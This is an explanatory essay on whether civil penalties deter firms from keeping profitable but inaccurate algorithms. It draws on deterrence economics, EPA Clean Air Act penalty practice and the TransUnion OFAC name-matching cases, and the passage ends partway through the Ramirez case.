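# Do civil penalties deter firms from leaving profitable algorithms inaccurate?

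## How a penalty can outweigh the profit from an inaccurate algorithm

A civil penalty is money that a court or regulator orders a lawbreaker to pay to the state. It differs from damages, which go to the victims, and from criminal punishment, which can include prison. Legislatures attach civil penalties to many business rules, including those on pollution, consumer protection, privacy and, more recently, artificial intelligence. One purpose is deterrence, since a firm that foresees the penalty should conclude that breaking the rule is not worth it.

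Algorithms now make or shape many of the decisions that these rules govern. They screen bank customers for fraud, match names to criminal records, estimate fares and filter advertisements. All of them make mistakes, which come in two kinds. A false positive flags something that the algorithm should have let through, such as an honest customer whom a bank's fraud filter rejects. A false negative is a failure to flag something that the algorithm should have caught, such as a fraudster who is allowed to open an account.

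Some mistakes are too expensive for anyone to remove. The harder case is a firm that knows its algorithm is wrong and could correct it, but earns more by leaving it alone. Whether a civil penalty changes that firm's mind depends on how the penalty compares with the extra profit. Jeremy Bentham set out the basic arithmetic in the eighteenth century.

### Why a wrong algorithm can be worth keeping

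A firm has reason to care about its algorithm's mistakes only to the extent that they affect its profit. *Regulation of Selection Technologies* (Obidzinski and Verdier, 2026) models a monopoly that chooses the quality of its screening algorithm. The leading example is banks' filters for fraud and money laundering. A better algorithm excludes more of the customers who break the rules, but these customers are sometimes willing to pay more for the service than honest customers are. When they are, excluding all of them is not profitable, so the firm lets some through and the public bears the damage they do.

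Competition may not push a firm to fix an inaccurate algorithm. *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (Kumar, 2025) models two firms that sell AI models to buyers who differ in which kind of error they most want to avoid. One firm's model produces fewer false negatives and the other's produces fewer false positives, so each can charge a good price to the buyers who care most about its strength. A firm that reduces its weakness becomes more like its rival, and prices fall. For example, if the first firm has false positive and false negative rates of 20% each and its rival has rates of 10% and 30%, each charges 0.10 in the model's units and takes half the market. If the first firm cuts its false positive rate to 15%, its market share rises to about 56%, but its price drops to about 0.083 and its revenue falls by 7%, even before it pays for the improvement. A firm that beats its rival on both kinds of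 error already has the whole market, and reducing errors further does not change its revenue. The model assumes that buyers know the exact error rates, which real buyers rarely do. The paper shows that improving accuracy can fail to raise profit, but it has no data on how often this happens to actual firms.

Correcting an algorithm also costs money. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might work around the European Union's AI Act, cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17%. These costs give firms a reason to do no more than the letter of the law requires.

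An algorithm's errors often harm people other than its buyers. Gilman, in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology*, describes MiDAS, a system that Michigan used to detect benefit fraud. It ran on incomplete data, miscalculated, and treated innocent mistakes as fraud. Governments have kept spending millions on such systems, which vendors sell as efficient and accurate. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes a similar point about tools such as COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Poor classification harms the marginalised groups whom these tools wrongly rate as high-risk, and liability for those errors would give providers a reason to invest in better models.

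*"Maximum Possible Accuracy" in Credit Reports* (Hynes, 2017) raises the fair objection that anyone who wants to regulate accuracy must explain why the companies that use credit reports do not demand it themselves, since a lender loses money when a report misleads it. One answer is that a lender may lose the whole loan if it accepts a bad borrower, but loses only a little interest if it rejects a good one, even though that applicant may lose a house. Lenders will therefore push vendors much harder to fix errors that make bad borrowers look good than to fix the reverse.

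### The break-even penalty

A firm that counts only money will break a rule when it gains more than it expects to pay. The gain, or economic benefit, is whatever the firm got by not complying: costs it avoided or delayed, plus extra profit. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance that a regulator detects the violation and makes the firm pay. A violation therefore pays when:

gain > chance of paying × penalty

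The break-even penalty is the gain from the violation divided by the chance of paying. With any higher penalty, the violation loses money on average. The multiplier is one divided by the chance of paying, and the gain times the multiplier equals the break-even penalty.

Suppose a faulty model earns a firm an extra $10 million a year for three years, and leaving it alone saves a $2 million repair. The firm gains $32 million. If it has a one-in-four chance of having to pay a penalty, the break-even penalty is four times the gain, or $128 million. If the law caps the penalty at $1 million, the firm's expected cost is $250,000, less than 1% of the gain. Even an order to hand back the entire gain would not deter the firm, because it would expect to lose a quarter of the $32 million, or $8 million, and keep $24 million.

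Legal mistakes raise the break-even penalty further. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a dictionary survey of the field, explain that deterrence weakens when courts let violators off, which lowers the expected penalty for violating, and also when courts penalise firms that complied, which reduces the benefit of complying. If a regulator investigates innocent firms as often as it catches violators, and courts clear 10% of those violators and penalise 5% of those innocent firms, the break-even penalty in the example rises from $128 million to about $151 million.

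Damage to a firm's reputation adds to what it loses if it is caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this damage in an illustrative calculation for India's data protection law. Complying costs the firm 100 million rupees a year. If it violates the law, there is a 15% chance that a breach occurs and the regulator sanctions it, which would bring a penalty of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. The expected cost of violating is therefore 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying, and even a 3% chance would make complying less expensive. The book concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the penalty.

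That conclusion holds when the firm's only motive is to save a modest compliance budget. It is much less certain when the error itself brings in money. If the same firm made 600 million rupees from its violation, the 15% chance would no longer deter it, and a cap of 2.5 billion rupees may be too low.

### Stopping every violation, or only the harmful ones

So far the aim has been to make the violation unprofitable, which economists call complete deterrence. In much of the economic literature, the aim is instead optimal deterrence, which means that firms violate a rule only when they gain more than everybody else loses. *The Theory of Penalties and the Economics of Criminal Law* (Hylton, 2005) associates complete deterrence with Richard Posner and optimal deterrence with Gary Becker, and proposes a model of when each is right.

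The difference comes down to one term in a formula. Nash (1986), in *Optimal Civil Penalties*, a working paper from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sets out the standard version. A firm gains G* from a violation that causes a social injury of G, and it pays a penalty P with probability γ. Its expected gain is:

(1 − γ)G* + γ(G* − P) = G* − γP

If the penalty is G/γ, the injury divided by the chance of paying, the firm's expected gain from a violation is G* − G, where G* is its gain before any penalty. So the firm violates only if its gain exceeds the injury. A penalty of G*/γ reduces the expected gain to zero, and any higher penalty deters the firm regardless of the injury.

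The two rules can produce very different penalties. Suppose a $2 million repair would spare customers only $200,000 of harm, and the firm again has a one-in-four chance of paying. Under optimal deterrence, the penalty is $800,000. The firm will prefer the expected cost of $200,000 to the repair, and on this view it should, because society would otherwise spend $2 million to prevent $200,000 of harm. Under complete deterrence, the penalty is more than $8 million, and the firm makes the repair. If the faulty model with the $32 million gain does $100 million of harm, the harm-based penalty is $400 million and the gain-based penalty is $128 million. Either would stop the firm, though the gain-based penalty would only just do so.

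So the choice of aim changes the firm's conduct only where the gain exceeds the harm. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, similarly argued that if an offence always does more harm than it brings in gain, and enforcement costs nothing, penalties should be high enough to end it. Many profitable errors fit this description. When an algorithm overcharges customers, they lose what the firm gains, and there is usually some further harm, so both aims lead to the same conduct. The aims lead to different conduct when an error is expensive to remove and does little harm. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, questioned whether society should count an offender's gain as a benefit at all. If it should not, most of the case for tolerating profitable violations disappears.

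*Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) argues firmly for basing penalties on the victims' harm rather than the firm's gain, because a court's measurement errors then matter less. Suppose a firm gains $1,000 and is certain to pay. If the court puts the gain at $950 and orders the firm to pay that, the firm keeps $50 and will go ahead, whether the victims lose $2,000 or $200,000. If the court instead based the penalty on harm and underestimated it by $50, the penalty would still be well above the firm's gain. In a simulated population with gains and harms between $1 and $100, an error of at most a dollar in measuring each cut social welfare by 32% under gain-based liability and by less than 1% under harm-based liability.

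The same is true of the faulty model on a larger scale. If the true harm is $100 million, a court that multiplies its estimate of the harm by four could underestimate it by two-thirds and still deter the firm. If the court instead bases the penalty on the firm's gain, underestimating that gain by even a dollar would leave the firm with a profit.

But harm can also be hard to estimate when an algorithm causes it. A person wrongly rejected by a model may never learn of it, while the firm may have compared the faulty model with a corrected one and know exactly how much it earns from the fault. The 1993 paper concedes that gain is sometimes easier to establish, and it ends by proposing a compromise in which the court takes the estimated gain and adds a margin large enough to cover a likely underestimate. For a profitable error, that seems the most workable option, provided that the court also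 applies a multiplier to account for the three violators in four who never pay, since the margin covers only errors in the estimate.

### Where the chance of detection comes from

A chance of detection such as "one in four" is very hard to establish in practice, because to estimate it directly, a regulator would need to know how many violators it failed to catch. Nash criticized the standard formula for this and, more fundamentally, for treating a violation as a single event with a single chance of detection. The violations that the FTC deals with usually continue until somebody stops them, and the odds of detection can change during that time. Complaints take time to arrive and then accumulate, so a firm may run almost no risk in the first year of a violation and a large one in the fifth.

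One could repair the formula by giving each year its own multiplier. Nash tries this with an injury of $100 a year and a detection chance of 20% in the first year, 25% in the second and 100% in the third. The penalty is $500 for a firm caught in the first year, $400 in the second and $100 in the third. Although the arithmetic is right, the policy is absurd because the longest-running violator pays least. Firms would have a motive to falsify their records and argue in court that they had been breaking the law for years.

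Nash's alternative is based on how long violations last before an agency catches them, which the agency can observe. If the yearly chance of detection is constant, the right penalty is the yearly injury multiplied by the average number of years that violators go undetected. In FTC cases from 1974 to 1984, that average was 3.10 years across 44 cases in which firms had violated earlier orders, 1.46 years across 18 cases in which firms had ignored a formal notice, and 1.86 years across 25 cases about lending disclosures. In the 67 consumer cases, many of which began with complaints, the chance of detection appeared to grow with time, and the right penalty was 3.92 times the yearly injury at an interest rate of 5%.

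The break-even penalty for the faulty model depends on what "one in four" means. If it is the chance that the firm ever pays, the break-even penalty is $128 million. If it is the chance in each year, the firm has a 58% chance of being caught within three years, and detection also ends its gains for the remaining years, so the break-even penalty is only about $43 million. Anyone who proposes a multiplier has to say which chance they mean, because the choice can change the penalty threefold.

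Nash's method assumes that the firms the agency caught resemble those it didn't catch. That may be tolerable for a mail-order fraud that leaves thousands of angry customers. It is a poor assumption for a scoring model whose victims don't know their scores were wrong, because such cases may rarely appear in the agency's files.

The firm can also influence its chance of paying a penalty. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a market for AI systems in which the vendor decides, before any harm occurs, how auditable its product will be, and the customer decides how closely to monitor it. Together these choices affect the chance that harm will leave evidence a regulator can act on. If a firm keeps few logs and so lowers its chance of paying from one in four to one in ten, the break-even penalty for the same faulty model rises from $128 million to $320 million.

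An influential line of theory recommends combining a low chance of being caught with a high penalty. Polinsky and Shavell explain in their survey that inspectors cost money while penalties only transfer it, so a state could catch fewer violators, charge each one more, and get the same deterrence for less. The argument holds only if firms are indifferent to risk and courts are willing to impose enormous penalties. Becker noted that judges and juries may hesitate to convict when the punishment is very high, in which case a higher penalty is less likely to be imposed.

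### The case against a mechanical multiplier

Craswell (1999) argues in *Deterrence and Damages* that the multiplier is "almost never necessary" for optimal deterrence, because the usual argument for it assumes that a firm's chance of punishment stays the same however the firm behaves.

Craswell gives the example of a factory with a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. A change in its operations would reduce the damage to $5 million, which lowers the expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000. The factory should therefore make the change if it costs less than $10,000. If the factory pays for only one leak in four, the change reduces its expected liability by just $2,500, from $15,000 to $12,500, which is too weak an incentive. The standard argument is that multiplying the damages by four restores the $10,000 incentive.

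Suppose better conduct also improves the factory's chances in court, so that making the change lowers the probability of punishment from 25% to 10%. With no multiplier, expected liability falls from $15,000 to $5,000. The $10,000 saving equals what the improvement is worth, so the incentive is already right. A constant multiplier of four would raise the saving to $40,000, and the factory would spend up to four times the improvement's worth. The right constant multiplier would be two if the probability fell to 20%, and 0.8 if it fell to 5%, which would make the penalty less than the harm.

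A separate multiplier for each defendant would still work, but the careful factory would pay $50 million for its leak and the careless one only $24 million, because the careful factory is harder to catch. Few legal systems attempt this. They use one multiplier for everybody, such as the triple damages of US antitrust law, or one flat sum, or none.

This reasoning applies well to the ordinary errors that every model makes. A firm that faces a multiplied penalty for each error may overspend on accuracy, withdraw a useful product, or reduce one type of error by making more of another. Obidzinski and Verdier note that supervisors often penalise banks for serving bad customers but rarely for refusing good ones. In their model, a higher penalty for false negatives can leave honest customers worse off, and under some conditions it leads the firm to raise its price and choose a worse algorithm. They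 conclude that the regulator needs at least two instruments.

The objection is weaker against a firm that knows of a specific fault and keeps it for the money. Craswell distinguishes situations in which a firm can be sure of paying nothing if it complies. In those situations, the penalty only has to be large enough, and one that is too high does no harm because the firm can always avoid it. A firm that knows of a fault and how to repair it is close to this position. The law can keep it there by penalising failure to repair the fault, but not errors that remain after an honest attempt.

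### The forms a penalty takes

Statutes rarely contain anything like gain divided by the chance of detection. They use simpler rules, and each relates to the firm's profit differently.

A fixed cap limits a penalty to a set amount, whatever the firm's size or gain. A per-violation penalty charges a sum for each breach, so the total depends on what counts as a breach. A law can combine the two. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, once reported on one that limited nuclear penalties to $5,000 per violation and $25,000 for any 30 days. At the time, a utility that shut down a reactor had to spend about $300,000 a day on replacement power. Shutting down for one day to correct a fault therefore cost twelve times the maximum penalty for leaving it uncorrected for a month, and GAO judged the penalty to be of "little economic consequence".

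A turnover-based cap limits a penalty to a percentage of the firm's annual revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue for the gravest breaches. Such a cap grows with the firm, though revenue is only a loose guide to what a particular violation earned. Economists have long disagreed about whether penalties should depend on the offender's wealth. Bentham wanted them to be proportional to the offender's fortune, whereas Becker held that they should depend on the harm and the cost of enforcement, not the offender's income.

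Other rules base the penalty on the violator's gain. A US racketeering statute that Polinsky and Shavell cite in their 1993 paper allows penalties of up to twice the gross profits, and the Clean Air Act sets penalties at least equal to the value of delayed compliance. Disgorgement, where the law permits it, requires a firm to give up the profit from a violation. Because it takes nothing beyond that profit, it deters only a firm that is certain to be caught.

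The figures below show the differences for the faulty model, based on a one-in-four chance that the firm ever pays a penalty, 10,000 violations and annual revenue of $1 billion.

| Penalty | Sum if caught | Expected penalty | Expected profit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of $1 million | $1 million | $0.25 million | $31.75 million |
| Disgorgement of the whole gain | $32 million | $8 million | $24 million |
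| $5,000 per violation | $50 million | $12.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Twice the gain | $64 million | $16 million | $16 million |
| 7% of annual revenue | $70 million | $17.5 million | $14.5 million |
| Four times the gain | $128 million | $32 million | $0 |

Some of these results depend on the firm's revenue or how many violations it commits. The per-violation penalty would reach the break-even point at 25,600 violations, and the turnover-based penalty would reach it at revenue of about $1.8 billion.

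Courts and agencies can also set a penalty below the maximum, and US law commonly gives them a list of factors to weigh. J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *How are exact fine amounts determined* describes a typical list, from the federal rules for trucking companies. The factors are the nature, circumstances, extent and gravity of the violation, the violator's culpability, record of earlier offences, ability to pay and ability to stay in business, and whatever else justice and public safety may require. The list doesn't name the profit from the violation or the chance of detecting it, so an agency can count them only under the open-ended last item. The violator's ability to pay and to stay in business are named, and they are grounds for a smaller penalty.

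## Clean Air Act fines, which are meant to take back the profit

Unlike the trucking rules, the US Clean Air Act requires courts and regulators to consider the violator's economic benefit, among other factors, when they set a penalty. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the Act, has used that benefit as the starting point for its penalty calculations since 1978. Its policy for factories, power plants and other fixed sources of pollution is that any penalty should at least remove the gain from the violation. These cases don't involve algorithms, but they are relevant because the EPA's stated aim is to make violations unprofitable, and researchers have used its records to check whether it does.

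### How the agency calculates the gain

The EPA explained its method in a notice in the Federal Register (2005). A firm can gain by delaying spending on pollution control, by avoiding it altogether, or by obtaining what the agency calls an illegal competitive advantage. The last category covers any other gains, such as the profit from selling a banned pesticide. The agency uses a computer model called BEN, short for "benefit", to calculate the gains from delayed and avoided costs, and works out any competitive advantage case by case.

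Delayed costs usually come from equipment. Suppose a plant should have installed a scrubber, which cleans its exhaust gases, in 2000, but installs it only in 2010, after the agency catches it. The plant has still paid for the scrubber, so its gain is what it could earn on the money in the meantime. Atkinson (2023), in *Profiting from Pollution*, works through BEN's four steps for equipment that costs $1 million in 2010:

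1. Use an index of construction prices to estimate what the equipment would have cost in 2000. The answer is $708,192.
2. Calculate how much the firm would have had to invest in 2000 to have $1 million in 2010. At the average return that investors required over those years, about 9%, the answer is $426,003.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The firm was $282,189 better off in 2000 because it put off the purchase.
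4. Add ten years of returns to that sum. By 2010 the gain is $662,270.

The $708,192 would have grown to about $1.66 million by 2010. The firm then spent $1 million of it on the scrubber and kept the rest. The agency's rule of thumb, 5% of the delayed cost per year, gives a similar figure of $628,000.

Avoided costs are those the firm never pays, such as the labour and energy to run the scrubber during those ten years. Here the firm gains the money itself as well as the return on it. BEN calculates both kinds of gain after tax, because spending on pollution control would have reduced the firm's tax bill.

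The agency then adds an amount for the gravity of the violation. Under the EPA's penalty framework, staff rank violations by the actual or possible harm, the importance of the rule to the regulatory scheme, and whether the same data were available from other sources. To judge the harm, they look at the amount and toxicity of the pollutant, the sensitivity of the environment, the length of the violation and the size of the violator. They then adjust the total for factors such as wilfulness, cooperation, earlier violations and ability to pay.

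### Gains the method misses

BEN assumes that the firm would have earned the same revenue if it had complied, so it needs no data on revenue. That assumption fails if the violation let the firm sell more, open earlier or sell something illegal. The EPA Science Advisory Board, a committee of outside experts, reviewed this problem in *An Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage (ICA) Economic Benefit (EB) Advisory Panel* (2005). It found the agency's categories of competitive advantage unhelpful and proposed asking only how much the firm's profit rose because it did not comply.

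Answering that question requires estimating what the firm would have sold if it had obeyed the law. After two rounds of public comment, the EPA concluded that no general model could do this, because circumstances vary too much.

Counting only costs can also overstate the gain. Suppose a factory saves $10 on each unit by polluting and sells 100 units, saving $1,000. If it had complied, it would have sold only 80 units, because the last 20 earned less than $10 each and would have lost money. The factory gained $800 on the first 80 units and less than $200 on the rest, so a penalty of $1,000 takes more than the extra profit. The board showed that this holds in competitive markets and for monopolies, though not in every model of a market with a few large firms.

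Penalties are also hard to set when a firm expected a profit but never made one. The board gave the example of a company that illegally develops a wetland for a business that then fails. The company gained nothing, but it broke the law because it expected a profit. Most of the board's panel could imagine cases in which the penalty should be based on the expected profit, and one suggestion was to look for that figure in the company's business plan. But the panel could not agree on a general rule.

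The board's most serious criticism was that the calculation ignored the chance of detection. It recommended adding a multiplier and described how to estimate one with a method borrowed from wildlife counts. The less two independent observers' reports overlap, the more violations both have probably missed. Researchers used this method to estimate that somebody detected 87% of oil spills above 10,000 gallons. The Coast Guard could trace about 70% of detected spills to their source, so the overall chance of catching the polluter was about 60% and the multiplier was about 1.6.

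The board also wanted the agency to consider penalties based on harm, at least where the law is meant to promote economic efficiency. The EPA had just rejected a related proposal from a member of the public to charge violators either their gain or the damage they caused, whichever was less. The agency thought this would encourage firms to break the law whenever they expected to gain more than the measurable damage, so its aim is complete deterrence. It also thought the proposal would be unfair to competitors that had complied.

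### What violators kept after paying

Atkinson tested whether the penalties take back the profit, using 845 civil cases that the government took to court against fixed sources of air pollution, with complaints filed by 2019. For each case, the EPA's database records the penalty and the estimated cost of coming into compliance. Atkinson applied BEN's four steps to the compliance costs, then subtracted from the result the penalty and the cost of any environmental projects the firm carried out as part of the settlement.

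The database does not record when violations began or ended, so Atkinson measured each violation's length from the day the EPA referred the case to the Department of Justice to the day the government filed its complaint. The average was 2.7 years. Violations start before the referral and usually continue after the complaint, so the estimated gains are too small.

In 36% of the cases, the firm gained more than it paid in penalties. The total gain was $4.15 billion and the total penalties were $961 million, so penalties would have needed to be 4.3 times as large to remove the gain.

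That average combines very different results for small and large violations. When the gain was below about $706,000, the typical penalty exceeded it, often many times over. Among the quarter of cases with the highest compliance costs, the median gain was 6.3 times the penalty, and among the top 5% it was 16.7 times. If the agency quadrupled every penalty, it would charge firms with small violations far more than they gained and still leave most of the largest violations profitable.

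The copper company ASARCO, for example, agreed in 2015 to spend an estimated $150 million to bring an Arizona smelter into compliance, pay a $4.5 million penalty and spend $9 million on local projects such as paving a road. Atkinson estimates that the company gained $32.6 million by delaying compliance from 2011 to 2015, which left it $19.1 million ahead after the penalty and the local projects. But the violation began in 2005, the company did not fully comply until 2019, and the work cost $229 million. Using those figures, the gain could have been as high as $185 million, though somewhat less if the company spread its spending over the last four years.

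The results hold even if the data contain large errors. If the EPA had overestimated every compliance cost tenfold, 15% of the violations would still have been profitable. The total gain would fall to the level of the penalties only if the estimated costs were about five times too high or the estimated delays nearly five times too long.

Unlike BEN, Atkinson's formula treats the whole cost of compliance as delayed, which understates the gain by leaving out running costs that firms avoided for good. It also ignores tax, which overstates the gain. Even if tax had reduced every gain by 40%, the total would still be about $2.5 billion, more than two and a half times the penalties.

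These figures describe only firms that the government caught. Atkinson contrasts them with an earlier study by Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, who calculated that the chemical company DuPont could expect to profit from its toxic emissions if the chance of detection was below 19%. Many of the violations in Atkinson's data would have been profitable even if detection had been certain. If only one violator in four paid a penalty, total penalties would have to be about 17 times higher, rather than 4.3 times, to remove the expected gain.

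The EPA could have asked for more in every profitable case, so a low legal maximum does not explain why these violations stayed profitable. The law allows penalties of up to $101,439 a day for each violation, or about $37 million a year, yet no firm in the data paid more than $24 million, including projects. ASARCO's maximum was about $139 million, roughly ten times what it paid.

Atkinson's main explanation is that the agency has limited resources and wants the pollution to stop. Almost every case settles, and a firm facing a larger penalty is more likely to fight it in court while it keeps polluting. The fall in emissions after the average profitable case was worth between $67 million and $346 million a year to society. An official might reasonably give up $20 million in penalties to get that result a year sooner. But other firms can then expect similar terms, which weakens their reason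 to comply before they are caught.

The size of the harm also rules out the explanation that the agency was letting firms commit violations when their gains exceeded the damage. The most profitable violations tended to do the most harm.

### Why modest fines can still deter

Atkinson measured what violators gained. Studies of how firms respond to fines are more encouraging. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) followed 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States that had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month. The study used nearly 33,000 of these reports from 1990 to 1996 to test whether mills were less likely to exceed their limits after a regulator fined any mill in the same jurisdiction, usually a state.

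One additional fine reduced the chance of a violation at mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, which accounted for a 64% reduction in the first year and 27% in the second. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

Regulators do not fine at random, so Shimshack and Ward had to separate the effect of a fine from whatever else was happening in that state. They controlled for the state, the year, the season, the mill's size and its average record, and they allowed for the possibility that inspectors visit plants they already suspect. Mills might also have responded to fines by falsifying their reports. Reported compliance after a fine was no different when an inspector was present, which is evidence against falsification but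 does not rule it out.

The size of a fine mattered much less than whether the regulator imposed one. A fine 1% larger reduced violations by only about 0.11%, which suggests that doubling a fine would reduce them by roughly 7%. Mills do not know how strict their regulator is, and in this period few detected violations led to any sanction. When one mill was fined, the others in the state therefore learned that the regulator was willing to punish, and could raise their estimates of their own chance of being fined.

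Violations can also raise a firm's later fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied Clean Air Act enforcement from 2007 to 2013, using 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants. The EPA could designate repeat or serious offenders as high priority violators, which brought more inspections and higher fines until they fixed the problem. For example, a Texas refinery with this status was fined double the usual amount for another small release in 2012. It lost the status in 2013, after two investments in pollution control.

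Blundell and colleagues inferred from the timing of plants' investments that being a high priority violator was as unwelcome to the average plant as a fine of $10,900 every quarter, on top of the actual fines and inspections. The reason may be damage to the plant's reputation and its relations with the surrounding community. In the published version of *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), they estimated that if fines did not escalate for repeat offenders, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines. To keep the damage constant, total fines would have to rise by 519%. These results come from simulations, so they depend on the model of how plants decide.

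The two bodies of evidence are consistent because the gains from violating differed in size. Most of the mills already had treatment equipment and could stay within their limits through maintenance, attention and slightly lower production. A modest increase in the expected penalty could therefore outweigh what they saved by neglecting these measures. The most profitable violations in Atkinson's study involved equipment worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. At the average cost, ten years as a high priority violator would cost a firm $436,000, just over 1% of ASARCO's estimated gain. Scrutiny probably costs large plants more than the average, but it would have to cost them vastly more to make up the difference.

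*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a study of online tracking for targeted advertising, cites the environmental law scholar Michael Faure's warning that a fine that is too low can also have a "perverse learning effect". A company that had feared a large penalty learns that it can afford the actual one, and its competitors learn that they could too.

### What carries over to algorithms

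A regulator can treat the cost of repairing an algorithm much like the cost of a scrubber. It can find out what the firm eventually spent on engineers, data and testing, and calculate what the firm gained by delaying the repair. The EPA's method could work well when a firm neglected accuracy only to save money.

A calculation like BEN's works badly when the error brings in revenue. The faulty model from the previous section earned an extra $10 million a year for three years and needed a $2 million repair. If a regulator then orders the repair, the firm has only delayed that cost. At a return of 8% a year, and ignoring inflation and tax, the delay was worth about $520,000. The calculation would include that sum but leave out the $30 million in extra earnings.

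Estimating the missing revenue requires working out what the firm would have earned with an accurate algorithm, and the EPA found no general formula for questions of that kind. Australian courts faced a similar lack of proof when they penalised Uber and Trivago. But a firm can run two versions of its software at once and compare their earnings, which it can't do with a smelter. If it has done so, the results may be better evidence of its gain than anything the EPA usually has. Internal forecasts could serve the same purpose as the business plan in the wetland example, by showing what the firm expected to earn when it decided not to fix the error.

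The deterrent effect of modest fines may be harder to reproduce among firms that use scoring or ranking algorithms. The paper mills had numerical limits, reported their discharges every month and were inspected about once a year, so a mill that saw its neighbour fined had good reason to think the regulator could find its violations too. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which severe penalties deter only if the regulator is committed to gathering information. Firms that use these algorithms seldom have to report their error rates, so when a regulator fines one of them, the others learn that it is willing to punish, but not that it is likely to discover their own errors.

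## TransUnion's name matching and the duty of accuracy

From 2002, TransUnion, one of the three largest credit reporting agencies in the United States, sold lenders an alert that wrongly linked thousands of people to a government sanctions list because its software compared only names. The company kept matching on names alone until 2013, although a federal appeals court had pointed out in 2010 that it could check birth dates. The two main lawsuits sought private damages, not civil penalties. But punitive damages, like civil penalties, are meant partly to deter, so the cases are a fair test of whether large awards get a firm to correct its algorithm.

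### An alert based on names alone

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people American businesses may not deal with, including suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A business that deals with someone on the list can owe a penalty even if it did not know the person was listed. US Trade Monitor's *California Court Orders TransUnion to Pay Record $60M for FCRA Violations* (2017) put the maximum penalty at nearly $290,000 per transaction. TransUnion saw a market in this risk and offered lenders an add-on called OFAC Advisor, which placed an alert on the first page of a credit report when the applicant's name resembled one on the list.

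According to Chief Judge McKee (2010) in *Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC*, TransUnion ran the alert by sending only the applicant's name to software from a vendor, Accuity, even when it also had the person's birth date and address. It reported a match whenever the names were similar, so that "Cortez" matched "Cortes", and it did not check the results.

Searching by name alone was cheap because it worked for every entry on the list, including those with no birth date or address. The mistakes also cost TransUnion little, because its paying customers had little reason to complain about false positives. A lender that missed a listed person risked a heavy penalty, while a lender that received a false alert lost some time or perhaps a sale. In a 2011 letter to the Treasury, printed with the trial record in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2021), TransUnion wrote that some customers' auditors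 wanted more transactions flagged.

A birth-date check would have removed many of the false matches. Sandra Cortez, the first person to win a case over the alert, was 27 years older than the Colombian woman whose name resembled hers. Sergio Ramirez, who brought the second case, was 12 and 24 years younger than the two men on the list whom the software matched to him. A rule that discarded any match with birth years more than ten years apart would have cleared both Cortez and Ramirez.

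TransUnion's own staff proposed that rule in July 2011. They had at first advised against using birth dates because any such rule would also remove some true matches, but they changed their recommendation after meeting the company's lawyers. Their objection was correct in principle, since a wrong birth date could hide a true match, but TransUnion could not show that the alert had ever found one.

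### What the law requires

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit reporting agencies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". Not every error is punishable under the Act. Courts decide whether a procedure was reasonable by weighing the harm an error could do against the burden of preventing it. This resembles the comparison of harm and repair cost in optimal deterrence.

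The standard also requires more than literal truth. McKee gave the example of a report that a person was "involved" in a credit card scam, which would be true but badly misleading if the person was the victim.

An agency that negligently breaks the law must pay for the harm the victim can prove. If it broke the law knowingly or recklessly, each victim can instead claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and a jury can add punitive damages. The law doesn't cap the total for a class action. The FTC can separately seek civil penalties. Magistrate Judge Corley (2017), in *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC*, gave the maximum as $2,500 for each knowing violation.

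### Cortez, and what TransUnion changed

Cortez tried to buy a car in Colorado in March 2005. TransUnion's report on her carried the alert, the dealership talked about calling the FBI, and she spent hours there before she could leave. She then contacted TransUnion four times, and the company replied that her report contained no alert. It said this because the copies it gave to consumers left the alerts out. Lenders continued to see the alert on hers, and it was still there when she applied to rent an apartment in 2006. TransUnion's policy was never to investigate disputes about these alerts.

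A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 for the harm she suffered and $750,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge considered the punitive award excessive and gave her a choice between reducing it to $100,000 and a new trial on damages. She accepted the reduction under protest, so TransUnion owed $150,000. The appeals court upheld the result in August 2010. Under Supreme Court precedent it could not review a reduction that Cortez had accepted, but Judge McKee criticised the reasoning behind it, writing that a sum that might close a corner shop would not deter a company worth nearly a billion dollars.

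The jury found that TransUnion had been only negligent in its matching but reckless in hiding the alert from Cortez and refusing to investigate. It awarded punitive damages for the recklessness, not for the inaccuracy itself. After this case, the company therefore had a stronger reason to answer complaints than to produce fewer false matches.

By the time of the trial, TransUnion had blocked the alert for anyone named Sandra Cortez and for several similar names, but it had not changed the rule that produced the error. After the appeal, in November 2010, it changed the wording of the alert from "match" to "potential match". It also stopped treating Bob and Robert as the same name and began to require an exact match of first and last names, though the software still compared only names. According to the opinion reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix* (2020), changes of this kind reduced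 the rate of false positives from about 5% to about 0.5%. Such a large improvement for so little work suggests that the company could have made it years earlier.

### Ramirez and the $60 million verdict

On 27 February 2011, less than three weeks after TransUnion dropped the Bob-and-Robert matches, Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife and father-in-law. The salesman refused to sell him a car, saying he was on "a terrorist list". TransUnion's report on Ramirez still used the old wording, which stated that his name matched. Two other companies, Experian and DealerTrack, had screened him that month and correctly found no match.

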